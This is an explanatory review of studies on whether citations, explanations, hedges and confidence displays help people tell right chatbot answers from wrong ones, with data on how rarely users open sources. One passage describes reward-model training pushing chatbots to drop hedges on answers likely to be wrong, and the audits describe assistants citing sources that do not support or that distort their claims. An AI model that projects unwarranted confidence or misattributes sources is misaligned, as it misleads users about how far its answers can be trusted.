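The main experiment, in August 2024, had 308 American adults answer eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictitious system whose name Chen and colleagues later reused. Every participant saw one reply for each combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three sources. The explanations gave supporting detail, such as population figures, not an account of how the model works. The sources were real web pages, relevant to the question and mostly accurate.

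The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns, calculated from those rates, show how often participants would answer correctly if Theta were right half the time, as it was in the experiment, or 90% of the time.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct if Theta is right 50% of the time | Correct if Theta is right 90% of the time |
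|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations raised agreement with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Adding sources to a bare answer raised agreement by about 6 percentage points when the answer was right and lowered it by 10 when the answer was wrong. The rise for right answers was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was (p = 0.002).

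Chatbots usually explain their answers, so results for explained answers are a better guide to ordinary use. Adding sources to these answers raised agreement with right ones by less than 2 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by about 6. At these rates, if a chatbot gave 1,000 explained answers and 900 were right, adding sources would lead people to accept about 15 more right answers and 6 fewer wrong ones.

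Sources without an explanation protected people best against wrong answers. But based on the rates in the table, people would do better with both sources and an explanation if Theta were right more than about 57% of the time, because explanations made them accept many more of its right answers. This assumes that people would respond the same way to a more accurate system and to questions they knew more about.

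Kim and colleagues attached sources to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, so the presence of sources didn't indicate which answers were right. Any improvement had to come from the content of the sources. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta when a page contradicted it. 29 participants said they had rejected answers because they came without sources, which was less sensible in this experiment.

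### Opinions and decisions moved in opposite directions

Participants also used a seven-point scale to rate how well each reply justified its answer. Adding sources to a bare answer raised that rating from 2.58 to 4.45 when Theta was right. When Theta was wrong, the rating rose from 2.81 to 3.90, even though people accepted fewer wrong answers when sources were included.

Kim and colleagues might have concluded that sources make people more likely to fall for mistakes if they had collected only ratings, as Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral did. The two results can both be true because people used the sources differently. Participants opened links in only about a quarter of the replies that included them. Those who never opened one could be impressed by the list of web addresses, while those who did could discover that Theta was wrong.

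The effect of sources on confidence is more worrying. Participants' confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.55 to 5.50 when Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. Some of the increase for wrong answers must come from people who read a source and correctly rejected Theta's answer. But 68% of participants still accepted the wrong answer when it came with sources, so many of them may have been more confident in a mistake.

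Kim and colleagues also looked at replies that contradicted themselves, which their think-aloud participants had treated as a warning. The researchers had not planted any contradictions, but three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained one. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent.

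That difference is larger than the effect of adding sources to an explanation, but it is based on three questions, and those wrong answers may have been less believable anyway. Contradictions also helped here partly because only the wrong answers contained any, whereas in Chen and colleagues' later study some right answers did too.

### Showing the evidence beside the claim

Links make people think better of both right and wrong answers. The evidence that links also help people tell the two apart comes mainly from Kim and colleagues' experiment, where the sources were good enough to expose Theta's mistakes. If this benefit depends on people seeing the supporting evidence, it should grow when they can see it without opening a separate page. Researchers tested several ways to make that possible in 2026.

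In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked people to judge facts that a language model had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. Participants saw the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the model's answer, or a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

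People who saw the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, and they worked faster. The explanations also saved time, but they led people to accept more answers and miss more errors. Software had picked the paragraphs by searching for the words of the finished answer, so they were a kind of after-the-fact citation. They still helped, because people could check whether the text supported the answer. However, everyone in this experiment knew their job was to find mistakes, and a user with an ordinary question may not read even three paragraphs. The full article also seemed to work better for complicated answers.

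In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested citations that lead to calculations instead of web pages. Their chatbot analyses records of what visitors do on a website. If it reports that 31.3% of a shop's South African mobile visitors abandoned their baskets, the user can point at the number and see that the system subtracted the 36% of those visitors who went on to the checkout from the 67.3% who put something in a basket.

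The researchers ran two experiments with 90 people each, comparing these citations with computer code and with no explanation. In one experiment every claim was right, and people rated them as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In the other, some claims were wrong, and people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had found that adding sources raised ratings of wrong answers. The results may differ because a web address can impress someone who learns nothing from it, whereas readers can check whether a displayed calculation produces the number in the sentence. These experiments are promising but not conclusive, because they had only about 30 people per condition and measured ratings instead of decisions.

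People may also become more sceptical without acting on it. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 participants used a system that links each claim in an answer about research papers to the evidence for it. They reported less trust in language models than when they used a plain version (by 0.44 standard deviations), but their reliance on the answers did not clearly change. The researchers noted that several participants made few edits because they were short of time. The small sample could also have hidden a modest change in reliance.

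All these tests used evidence that could reveal a mistake. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a wider audit of AI search systems, found that 30.6% of citations distorted their sources. A reader who opens one of those sources may notice the distortion, but opening the link won't help if the source itself is wrong.

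## Do users check the sources, and would checking help?

A source helps users catch a chatbot's mistake only if they read it. Most people using a chatbot at home don't have a set task or a researcher to satisfy, as participants in an experiment do. The Center for News, Technology and Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation, studied conditions closer to everyday use by interviewing adults in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and kept up with current events. The interviewees shared their screens, thought aloud while using a chatbot of their choice, and went through some of their past conversations.

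CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* found that most participants took links as an assurance that an answer was accurate, and few opened the sources every time. They typically opened the list of sources or hovered over the links to see which sites were there, then judged the answer by the sites' names. One American felt no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to".

A person's offer of a source is stronger evidence than a chatbot's that the source supports the claim. Someone who gives a colleague a page number risks embarrassment if the page doesn't match what they said, so the offer is some evidence that it will. A system that adds links automatically doesn't run that risk. Its links would reassure users in the same way only if enough other people opened them, reported mismatches and got the company to fix them.

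Interviewees also spoke of chatbots as having "read" and "understood" the pages they linked to, and so assumed that the answers reflected those pages. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans. This resembles the database view in the Searchlight poll, and it overlooks that chatbots generate sentences, which can differ from their sources. Only one person, an American, wondered how much of an answer came from each linked site.

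People who checked usually did so because an answer clashed with what they already thought or because a mistake would have serious consequences. One Indian interviewee looked at whether ChatGPT's answers about the price of gold "match [their] thinking", while others confirmed a legal procedure on a government or law firm's website. CNTI gives no counts, because interviews like these can't show how common each habit is.

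### When a second chatbot agrees

Users most often checked an answer by comparing it with another chatbot's. Others used search engines, social media or people they trusted, and a few followed the links. Some told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" sources, which may improve the sources but doesn't show that the answer matches them.

The value of a second chatbot's agreement depends on whether the two make their mistakes independently. Suppose each is right on 80% of yes/no questions. If their mistakes are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. They agree on 68% of questions, and 94% of those shared answers are right (64 out of 68). But if both always summarise the same web page, they always agree, and the shared answer is still right only 80% of the time, so the agreement adds no evidence that it is correct.

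If they share a source on a fraction s of questions and are otherwise independent, and each is right with probability r, then

confidence after they agree = [s·r + (1 − s)·r²] / [s + (1 − s)·(r² + (1 − r)²)].

With r at 0.8 and s at one half, this gives about 86%. Agreement on a date or a name would be stronger evidence if the chatbots were independent, since two separate mistakes would rarely produce the same wrong answer. A shared source removes that advantage because both chatbots can copy its mistake.

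Assistants seem to share many sources. Vykopal and colleagues cite earlier research by Yang on more than 65,000 responses from several providers, which found that news citations were heavily concentrated in a few outlets. In their own tests, which used claims that fact-checkers had debunked, about 89% of the conversations with each of OpenAI's two models cited at least one fact-checking site, as did 80% of those with Perplexity and 63% of those with Qwen Chat. A second answer based on the same good fact-checker adds little but does no harm, whereas sharing a bad source is worse. On the war in Ukraine, the assistants cited around 130 disinformation sources between them, and roughly three-quarters had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. If two assistants give a user the same claim, both might be drawing on the same propaganda network.

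Checking with a search engine, as some students in Seymour and colleagues' study planned to do with Copilot's answers, can have the same weakness. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found that Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit were the most common sources in both Google's AI summaries and its ordinary results, together making up 15% of the sources in the summaries and 17% of those in the results. These totals don't show that the same pages appeared for the same question. Even when a page is shared, someone who opens it can at least discover that the chatbot misread it, which a second summary of that page may not reveal.

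Disagreement between chatbots is more useful than agreement. If two chatbots give different dates of birth for the same engineer, at least one is wrong, even if they share sources, and the user knows to look further.

### Logged clicks and reported clicks

The Pew analysis used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. They clicked on a link in the summary in just 1% of visits to pages that had one, and on an ordinary result in another 8%, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of those without.

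The 1% figure is imprecise. Pew collected the results pages in April by rerunning the searches, so some people may have seen different summaries or none, and it recorded at most three links from each summary. Both could have led it to miss clicks. It also counted a click towards the summary when the same link appeared in the ordinary results, which would raise the figure. But even if the true rate were three times as high, people would have clicked none of the summary's links on 97% of visits.

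The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that summaries halve clicks. Google produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. These searches would lead to different numbers of clicks even without summaries. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks when Claude Shannon was born may need only the date.

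People click on a summary's sources so rarely that distrust can't be leading many of them to check those sources. In August 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 adults for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. Of those who had seen the summaries, 46% had little or no trust in them. Distrustful people may prefer the ordinary results or ignore the summary. The browsing data don't show whether a person was checking the summary or never read it.

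People report clicking far more often than this. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025 for its *Generative AI and news report 2025*. Of those who had seen AI answers in search results in the past week, 33% said they always or often clicked the links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

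These figures seem too high to fit the Pew data, though the institute describes them as broadly in line with it. Even if "always or often" meant clicking only half the time and everyone else never clicked, people would have clicked on about 16% of summaries, assuming everyone saw equally many. The surveys covered different countries and months, and some respondents may have counted clicks on ordinary results, but including those clicks brings Pew's total to only about 9%. People probably remember the pages they opened better than the searches that ended with a summary.

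Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) gives the institute's latest figures on clicking through, which cover chatbots rather than search summaries. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to news sources from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. Among those who did, 42% said they always or often clicked through, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea, according to Press Gazette, a British trade publication. The 4% and 42% figures describe the same behaviour, since 42% of 9% is about 4%.

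Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports a lower figure from a British survey, in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Ipsos ran the survey for a publishers' association, whose members lose income when people don't click.

| Evidence | Who or what it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logged clicks, Pew, March 2025 | US visits to Google pages with an AI summary | Clicked on a link in the summary in 1% of visits |
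| Self-report, Reuters Institute, 2025 | People in six countries who had seen AI search answers | 33% say they always or often click |
| Self-report, Reuters Institute, 2026 | People in 27 markets who use chatbots for news | 42% say they always or often click |
| Self-report, Ipsos, 2026 | ChatGPT users in the UK | About 25% say they click |

People also click links for reasons other than checking. Among people who said they clicked through from chatbots, 51% did so for more detail and 44% to verify the facts. The Decoder notes that chatbot users mentioned verification much more often than people coming from search or social media. In the 2025 survey, 46% of those who trusted AI search answers said they regularly clicked the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may be using links to explore a subject further, or may come to trust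 the answers because the pages they open match them.

These figures don't include logged clicks on chatbots' own links. The closest observation in the earlier experiments comes from Ding and colleagues, whose participants hovered over citations in 9.77% of the answers that had them. Hovering shows only an address.

### What a checker would find

A user who opened every source would often find support for the chatbot's claims, but how often depends on what counts as support. Vykopal and colleagues measured "groundedness", the share of an answer's factual claims that at least one cited page supports. They split each answer into single claims, as Min and colleagues had done in 2023 to check text against Wikipedia. For each claim, software picked the five most relevant extracts from the cited pages, and a language model judged whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

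| Assistant | Claims supported by a cited page | Average sources per conversation | Average length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 14 | 363 words |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 20 | 466 words |
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 6 | 297 words |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 8 | 124 words |

In the answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Perplexity, roughly one claim in six or seven therefore lacked support, and in Qwen Chat's, one in four did. An unsupported claim may still be true, since the model could have produced it correctly from its weights. The judge could also have missed support outside the five extracts. When the researchers counted only support from sites with a good credibility rating, the scores fell to between 72% and 81%, partly because many ordinary sites had no rating.

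These rates are generous in one respect, because the researchers compared any part of an answer that had no citation of its own with every page cited in the conversation. A user is more likely to open the link beside the sentence, and in Amani and colleagues' stricter count, that link supported the claim less than half the time. Someone who opens that link and finds no support may conclude that the chatbot made the claim up, even when the evidence is on another cited page.

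Even a user who knows that about 15% of claims lack support will have trouble finding them. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and the cited pages support 17. Someone who checks three claims at random has a 40% chance of finding at least one unsupported claim. They would have to check nearly every claim to be sure of finding all three unsupported ones.

In a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists found more problems with answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked on it with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. The journalists assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. In announcing the results, EBU (2025) reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major inaccuracies, including invented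 details and outdated information.

The 31% is not the opposite of a groundedness score, because it counts whole answers rather than claims and includes answers whose attribution was missing, misleading or wrong. Where it was missing, a user who wanted to check would have had no link to open. Gemini also raised the figure a lot. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with fewer than 25% for the other assistants, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three must have averaged about 17%.

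The journalists worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for readers, so they had an interest in the result, but they were also well placed to notice errors about the news. Their results suggest that the assistants have improved somewhat. A BBC study published in February 2025 found significant issues in 51% of answers to questions about BBC stories, and the later audit found them in 37%. OpenAI has since replaced the models in Vykopal and colleagues' study too, so neither set of rates exactly describes the assistants of late 2026.

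Vykopal and colleagues' results for GPT-5 also give a reason to expect newer systems to cite better sources. In about 10% of conversations, the system automatically switched to a "thinking" mode that does more reasoning before answering. About 86% of the rated sources it cited in that mode were credible, compared with 70% otherwise. But because the switching was automatic, the questions may have differed between modes. A credible source can also fail to support the sentence beside it.

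In an audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) asked models about 140 specific Canadian news articles, with web search turned on. The responses linked to a Canadian site 52% of the time but named a Canadian source in the text only 28% of the time. People who judge answers by the names of the sources, as many of CNTI's interviewees did, would often have had to open or hover over the links to learn who had done the reporting.

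Careful checking is also tiring. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge answers from several language models in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also confused whether an answer was correct with whether it had support. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so they can't tell how much of the decline was due to denser tasks. Still, ordinary users have less reason to persist than these evaluators, whose whole job was to judge answers.

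### Is it reasonable not to check?

Speed is the main reason people use chatbots for information, and checking the answers uses up much of the time saved. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that in nine countries surveyed by the Reuters Institute in 2026, 64% said they used AI because it was faster and easier, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Even so, 75% of those who used it for factual questions trusted the answers. One interviewee in CNTI's *Chatbot Experience* got a five-day itinerary for Dubai in 15 to 20 seconds, and estimated that planning the trip from travel blogs and booking sites would have taken "four to five hours". Checking every hotel, ticket and opening time could take much of that time.

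Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong (e), how likely the check is to reveal a mistake (d), how much the mistake would cost (H) and how much the check costs (c). For an answer that the user would otherwise accept, checking pays when

e × d × H > c.

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, a check takes three minutes, and it reveals 70% of mistakes. Checking 100 answers takes 300 minutes and catches seven mistakes, which is about 43 minutes per mistake. Checking is worthwhile if a typical mistake would waste more than 43 minutes or do equivalent harm. If only 2% of answers are wrong, catching each mistake takes about three and a half hours. At either error rate, a person can reasonably skip the check when settling an argument about a film but should make it when working out a dose of medicine.

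By this rule, the interviewees who checked legal information on official websites acted sensibly, as did the American who relied fully on chatbots only for things of little personal importance. Many respondents to the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey also described AI answers as a first pass that they would confirm on health or politics, though the survey could not show whether they did.

The benefit of checking answers that seem wrong is harder to assess because it depends on how well the user knows the subject. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a user has time to check 20. A user who chooses at random would check two of the wrong answers on average. A well-informed user who picks the 20 most surprising answers might check seven. But a user who shares the misconceptions behind the chatbot's mistakes might find only one of the wrong answers surprising, and would do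 better choosing at random.

Such a user may still learn something from the other 19 checks, because opening the source can persuade them to accept a surprising but correct answer they would otherwise have rejected. Checking only surprising answers can therefore reveal a mistake by either the user or the chatbot, provided the other is right. It fails when both are wrong in the same way, because the answer then seems too obvious to check. Chen and colleagues' participants probably shared Theta's mistakes on difficult questions, where they accepted more of its wrong answers than its right ones. In everyday use, a chatbot's mistakes may match users' beliefs less often, because people ask about things they have no opinion on.

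People who know nothing about a subject have a different problem, since no answer surprises them. Several of CNTI's interviewees caught outdated information. One received last year's college football schedule, and another noticed that the linked articles about a developing story were a month old. Each noticed because they already followed the subject. Someone new to college football could have accepted the old schedule, even though they had more need to check it.

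Experience doesn't necessarily correct this. A clear majority of CNTI's interviewees remembered getting a wrong answer, though few could describe a particular case, and the mistakes didn't deter them from using chatbots again. They also knew only about the mistakes they had noticed. A user who checks only surprising answers will notice few of the errors in unsurprising ones, and may conclude that their instincts are reliable. Occasionally checking an answer that seems right would give them a fairer estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong.

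Checking also takes less effort when users check only the claims that a decision depends on. The traveller to Dubai can skip checking the description of a museum and just look up whether it is open on the day of the visit. The museum's website is a better place to look than a second chatbot, which could have found the same outdated page as the first.

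## Do expressions of doubt change how much people rely on an answer?

Few people will check every claim a chatbot makes, so it would help them to know which are most likely to be wrong. A system can help with an uncertainty display, which is any sign of how likely an answer is to be wrong. Four kinds are common: a hedge in the text, such as "I'm not sure, but"; a percentage beside the answer; a highlight on doubtful words; and a standing warning that the system can make mistakes.

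### Where the signal comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) sorts methods for estimating a model's uncertainty into three groups. One group uses the probabilities that the model computes as it generates each token. If the model gives "1916" a probability of 95% in a sentence about Claude Shannon's birth, software can treat that number as confidence in the date. But the probability that a token comes next can differ from the probability that the sentence is true. After "Shannon was born", the model might give "on" 50% and "in" 40%, and either word could begin a true statement. The model might also give a high probability to a false date that appears on thousands of web pages.

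Another method is to ask the model the same question several times. If nine of ten replies give 1916, the system could report 90% confidence. This avoids the problem of wording, as long as the software can detect when two replies mean the same thing. However, a model can repeat the same mistake ten times.

The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask how confident it is. The reply, perhaps "90%", is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may not match how often the model is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found such statements less accurate than confidence calculated from token probabilities.

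A company could show any of these signals to users as hedged wording, a percentage or highlighted text. A standing warning doesn't depend on a signal, because it is the same for every answer.

### Checking only the hedged answers

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and hedges 20 of them. Ten of the hedged answers are wrong, as are 8 of the other 80. A user who checks only the hedged answers will catch 10 of the 18 mistakes, assuming that checking a wrong answer always reveals the mistake. If the chatbot had hedged 20 answers at random, checking those would catch 3.6 mistakes on average. Hedges therefore help people choose what to check only to the extent that hedged answers are more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones.

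Even good hedges could leave a careful user worse off. Someone who used to check 60 of the 100 answers at random would have caught 10.8 mistakes on average. If they now check only the 20 hedged answers, they do a third of the checking but catch 10 mistakes, because they no longer check the 80 answers that contain the other eight.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A system can be perfectly calibrated without helping users find its mistakes. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, and 82 are right. If it marked every answer "82% sure", it would be perfectly calibrated, but users would not know which ones to check. Now suppose it marked 20 doubtful answers "90% sure", though only half were right, and the other 80 "99% sure", though only 90% were right. It would be badly overconfident, but a user who checked the answers marked 90% would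 still catch 10 mistakes.

Researchers measure the two properties separately. To measure calibration, they often group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. This average, called the expected calibration error, is 0 for the system that always gives 82% confidence and 0.15 for the overconfident one (0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.40). To measure discrimination, they find how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The system that always gives 82% scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the overconfident one scores 0.72.

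### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the effect of hedges in a September 2023 experiment with 404 Americans. Participants answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions and could use any resource they liked. Some had no AI system. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, four right and four wrong, and the researchers told them the answers came from "AI system A".

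In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge instead of a plain "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose the hedged answers at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

People who saw first-person hedges gave the right answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for those who saw none. Impersonal hedges raised the figure to 67.9%, but that difference could be due to chance. The table shows the estimated share of right final answers when the system was right and when it was wrong.

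| Group | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| Some first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI system | 77.9% | 64.7% |

People without the system did best overall, at 74.2%, but those with it saw answers that were wrong half the time. At the rates in the table, people would do better with unhedged AI answers than without AI if the system were right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, it would need to be right only about 58% of the time.

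Randomly placed hedges can help if they lead people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged answers. People who can't or won't search would benefit less.

The researchers conclude that first-person hedges work better, but their comparison of individual answers complicates this. An impersonal hedge lowered agreement with the system from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. Impersonal hedges raised the share of correct final answers by 15 percentage points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the system was right. First-person hedges raised it by 8 points when the system was wrong and lowered it by only about 3 or 4 when the system was right.

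Part of the first-person group's advantage came from answers that had no hedge. When the system was wrong and gave a plain "Yes" or "No", this group was right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% for people who saw impersonal hedges on other answers and 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Reading "I'm not sure" on some answers may have made people more careful about all of them. These comparisons are exploratory and rest on only four wrong answers, so they are better treated as a hypothesis than as advice on wording.

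First-person hedges also made people less willing to depend on the system. Their average willingness was 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. Adding these hedges to help users may therefore lead some of them to stop using the system.

### A plain answer reads as a confident one

Most chatbot answers contain no hedge, so it matters how people treat answers without one. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people play a trivia game about the capitals of little-known countries with an AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on nearly 90% of answers with confident openings, such as "I'm certain it's", and looked up about 90% of those that began with a hedge. They relied on answers with plain openings,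 such as "The answer is", almost as often as on those with confident ones.

Hiding the rest of the answer probably exaggerated the influence of the wording, because participants had little else to judge by. But they had reason to treat a plain opening as a sign of confidence only if they assumed that Marvin would have hedged when it was likely to be wrong. That assumption, though reasonable about a careful colleague, is a poor one about a chatbot that rarely hedges.

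The researchers then had three new groups of 25 play 50 rounds each, with full answers and feedback. Players won a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking it up. One group saw confident wording on every right answer and hedges on every wrong one. These players made the best choice 97% of the time, so people can use hedges very well when they are reliable.

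For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers in confident wording during the first 20 rounds. Players chose well in 76% of those rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, although the wording was perfectly reliable by then. When Marvin instead hedged on right answers early on, players recovered completely, from 66% to 98%. This suggests that a few confident mistakes can do lasting damage to how people use a system's wording. The groups were small, though, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't trying.

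Training may be one reason that chatbots seldom hedge. Many developers train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot to score well on it. When Zhou and colleagues used one reward model to score the openings of answers about capital cities, plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human ratings used to train it, people also chose hedged texts somewhat less often than plain ones. Raters may prefer "It's Nouakchott" to "Maybe it's Nouakchott" simply because they like direct answers, but a chatbot trained on many such choices will tend to drop the "maybe" even when its answer is likely to be wrong.

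### Longer explanations raise confidence

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people can tell from a chatbot's explanation whether its answer is right. They used GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o for trivia. In total, 301 Americans each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from token probabilities. For trivia, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true or false and used the probability of "true".

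On the discrimination measure, where 0.5 is chance, the models scored 0.75 to 0.78 and people scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached readers.

People also overestimated how often the answers to the multiple-choice questions were right. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers picked questions evenly across levels of model confidence, so the models got only half to two-thirds of them right. Participants who were used to asking chatbots easier questions would have expected higher accuracy.

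In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations of different lengths that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' confidence followed the wording closely, but it also rose with length, so a long explanation can cancel some of the effect of a hedge. The extra length did not help readers pick out mistakes. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5) and 0.57 for bare statements of about nine words.

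The wording in these experiments did not depend on how confident the model was. When GPT-3.5 was told to be unsure about a physics question it had answered correctly, it wrote that two carts might be moving in different directions after they had stuck together. Readers may have reacted to odd reasons like this one as well as to the expressed doubt.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Participants across these experiments chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

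This limits every kind of uncertainty display, because learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one. Kim and colleagues' participants could respond to a hedge by searching the internet, whereas these participants had only their own knowledge of subjects that few of them had studied.

### What does "85% confident" mean?

Users can interpret the same confidence percentage differently, even though a percentage looks more exact than "I'm not sure". When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users, most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence". Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One, P3, thought high confidence meant the system had already "double-checked", so there was no need to check again. Several people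 changed their interpretation during the interview.

These readings would lead to different behaviour. A reader who takes 85% as the chance that an answer is right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong. A reader who thinks 85% of the text is accurate should look for the faulty part, while P3 would not look for errors.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 Americans in June 2025. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The reply was right or wrong, and came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or no added cue. High confidence appeared as often on wrong answers as on right ones.

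People rated answers with a high-confidence display 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those with a low-confidence display 3.62, so they thought even answers marked as doubtful were fairly accurate. The gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation, and it was no clearer when confidence was shown as a percentage than when it was shown as a label or in the wording. Whether the answer was right made a difference of the same size.

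That is a much weaker effect than Zhou and colleagues found, probably because people could read the whole answer and had nothing to win or lose. The experiment also measured people's impressions rather than their reliance. When Villavicencio and colleagues showed a single uncertainty score with each answer, it did not clearly change how often people agreed with the system, but it made them slightly less confident in their own answers (4.09 out of 5, compared with 4.25 when no score was shown).

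In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident in an answer about health.

### Highlighting doubtful words

A highlight can show which part of an answer to check. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In an initial experiment with 90 people, those using an AI search tool took about half as long as those using a traditional search engine, and did about as well on routine comparisons. On a comparison that the AI tool tended to get wrong, only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

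A second experiment gave 120 people the AI tool. One group saw no highlights, another saw measurements in red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw numbers with higher probabilities in green. On the difficult comparison, 26% of people without highlights chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. Most people without highlights decided after one query, while most people with them asked again.

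This is the largest benefit in any of these experiments, but the conditions were close to ideal. The researchers had set the tool to give wrong measurements only on the first query of the difficult comparison, so anyone who asked again would get the right numbers. They also highlighted only measurements, where a low probability is likely to reflect doubt about the fact. On an ordinary word, it may mean only that there were several ways to say the same thing.

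Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of showing a chatbot's uncertainty. Their 192 participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree, answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a small version of GPT-4o that was right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty display. The others saw a single score for the answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words based on their token probabilities.

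The shading increased agreement with the system from 67% to 73%. The estimated increase was about six points both when the system was right and when it was wrong. People may have taken unshaded words as confirmed, just as Zhou and colleagues' participants took a plain answer as a confident one, but the shading study did not test this.

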